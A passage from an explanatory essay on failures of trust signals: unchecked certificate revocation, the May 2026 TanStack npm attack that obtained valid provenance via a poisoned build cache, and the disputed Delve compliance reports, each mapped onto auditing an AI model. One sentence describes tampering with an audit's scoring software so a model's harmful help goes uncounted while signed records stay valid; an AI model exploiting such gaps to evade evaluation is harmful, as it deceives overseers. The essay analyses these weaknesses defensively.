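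Browsers often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, and Liu and colleagues found that none of the mobile browsers they tested did. If browsers had rejected revoked certificates, site owners who kept using them would soon have noticed. Checking could be slow and use a lot of data, which matters most on a phone. The rules required an unrevoked certificate, so the failure was in software that skipped the check.

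The online status check also weakened privacy, because whenever a browser asked a CA about a certificate, the CA learned which website someone was visiting and from which internet address. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, turned off its online status service on 6 August 2025. It now publishes only revocation lists, which don't reveal which websites a particular person visits. Google's CA planned to follow, but it postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

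Instead of relying on everyone to check, the industry has been making certificates expire sooner, much as Rivest proposed in 1998. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree common rules, approved a schedule of shorter maximum lifetimes, which Unmitigated Risk summarises:

| From | Longest lifetime for a website certificate |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
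| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt planned to offer 45-day certificates from May 2026 (de Wet, *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*).

A short lifetime works well when someone steals one website's key, because the certificate soon expires even if nobody checks for revocation. It wouldn't have stopped the DigiNotar hacker, who could have kept issuing new certificates while the break-in lasted. Short lifetimes also depend on easy renewal, which is possible for web addresses but not for tests like A's.

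V's staff might also skip checking whether A has withdrawn its finding on M, especially if asking A would reveal that V was about to make a decision.

### Malicious software with valid provenance

Developers can attach a signed record, known as provenance, to software to identify its source code and the system that built it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious software with valid provenance.

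The target was TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites. Developers download it from npm, a public registry of software packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by the group behind the SLSA build standards, explains the attack. It had three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check was badly configured and ran the attacker's code with the project's own permissions.
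2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. When TanStack's real release process ran, it loaded the altered files. They copied a temporary identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish packages in TanStack's name.

Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from developers' computers and tried to infect any other packages those developers maintained. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

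The attackers obtained genuine provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, release process and build service. A user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

According to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only SLSA level 2, though some reports said that the packages met level 3. Level 2 authenticates the build service but doesn't require it to keep builds separate. Level 3 requires the service to prevent a build from altering another build's cache or reaching the signing credentials. SLSA argues that a level 3 service would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but it also concedes that someone who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain valid provenance.

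Outside researchers noticed the attack within about twenty minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone undetected for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests. The release runs were marked as failures even though they had already published the packages, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the problem. TanStack has since removed the dangerous configuration, emptied its caches and locked the outside components its builds use to exact versions.

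The provenance was accurate, and the software that checked it worked. The false premise was that a package built by TanStack's release process must contain what TanStack's developers intended. One of SLSA's suggested defences doesn't need that premise. An independent organisation builds the same source code on its own computers and compares the result with the published package. If untampered builds always come out identical, a poisoned cache in the first build shows up as a difference.

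In an AI audit, someone could tamper with A's scoring software so that no answer counts as serious help. An enclave could still sign an accurate record that A's test ran on M.

### Compliance reports and the Delve dispute

Investigators eventually agreed on what had gone wrong in each of the cases above, but the dispute over Delve is unresolved. Delve is a startup that helps companies obtain compliance documents, including the SOC 2 reports that business customers ask for before trusting a supplier with their data.

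In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver wrote *Delve* on behalf of a group of people who had dealt with the company and were surprised by how little work they had to do. It describes the product as mostly ready-made SOC 2 documents for customers to adopt and sign. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises the allegations that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, have announced that they are moving to competitors.

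Delve disputes the claims and says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, described the situation as still unfolding.

Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity. Honest auditors also reuse wording, and two companies that require passwords of the same length will describe the rule in much the same way. Templates wouldn't explain fabricated evidence, but matching sentences aren't enough to determine whether anyone fabricated it. That requires the underlying records, such as access logs and the auditors' notes.

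If the allegations are true, the false premise was that an auditor had tested the controls described in each report. The logic would have been correct, and a valid signature would have made no difference. If Delve is right, the reports may be sound despite their shared wording.

A consultant could prepare findings for A, B and C from one template without anyone testing M. If A, B and C each signed their findings and sent them to V, V's computer would count them as three audits. Repeat testing by a second auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment, would help expose this.
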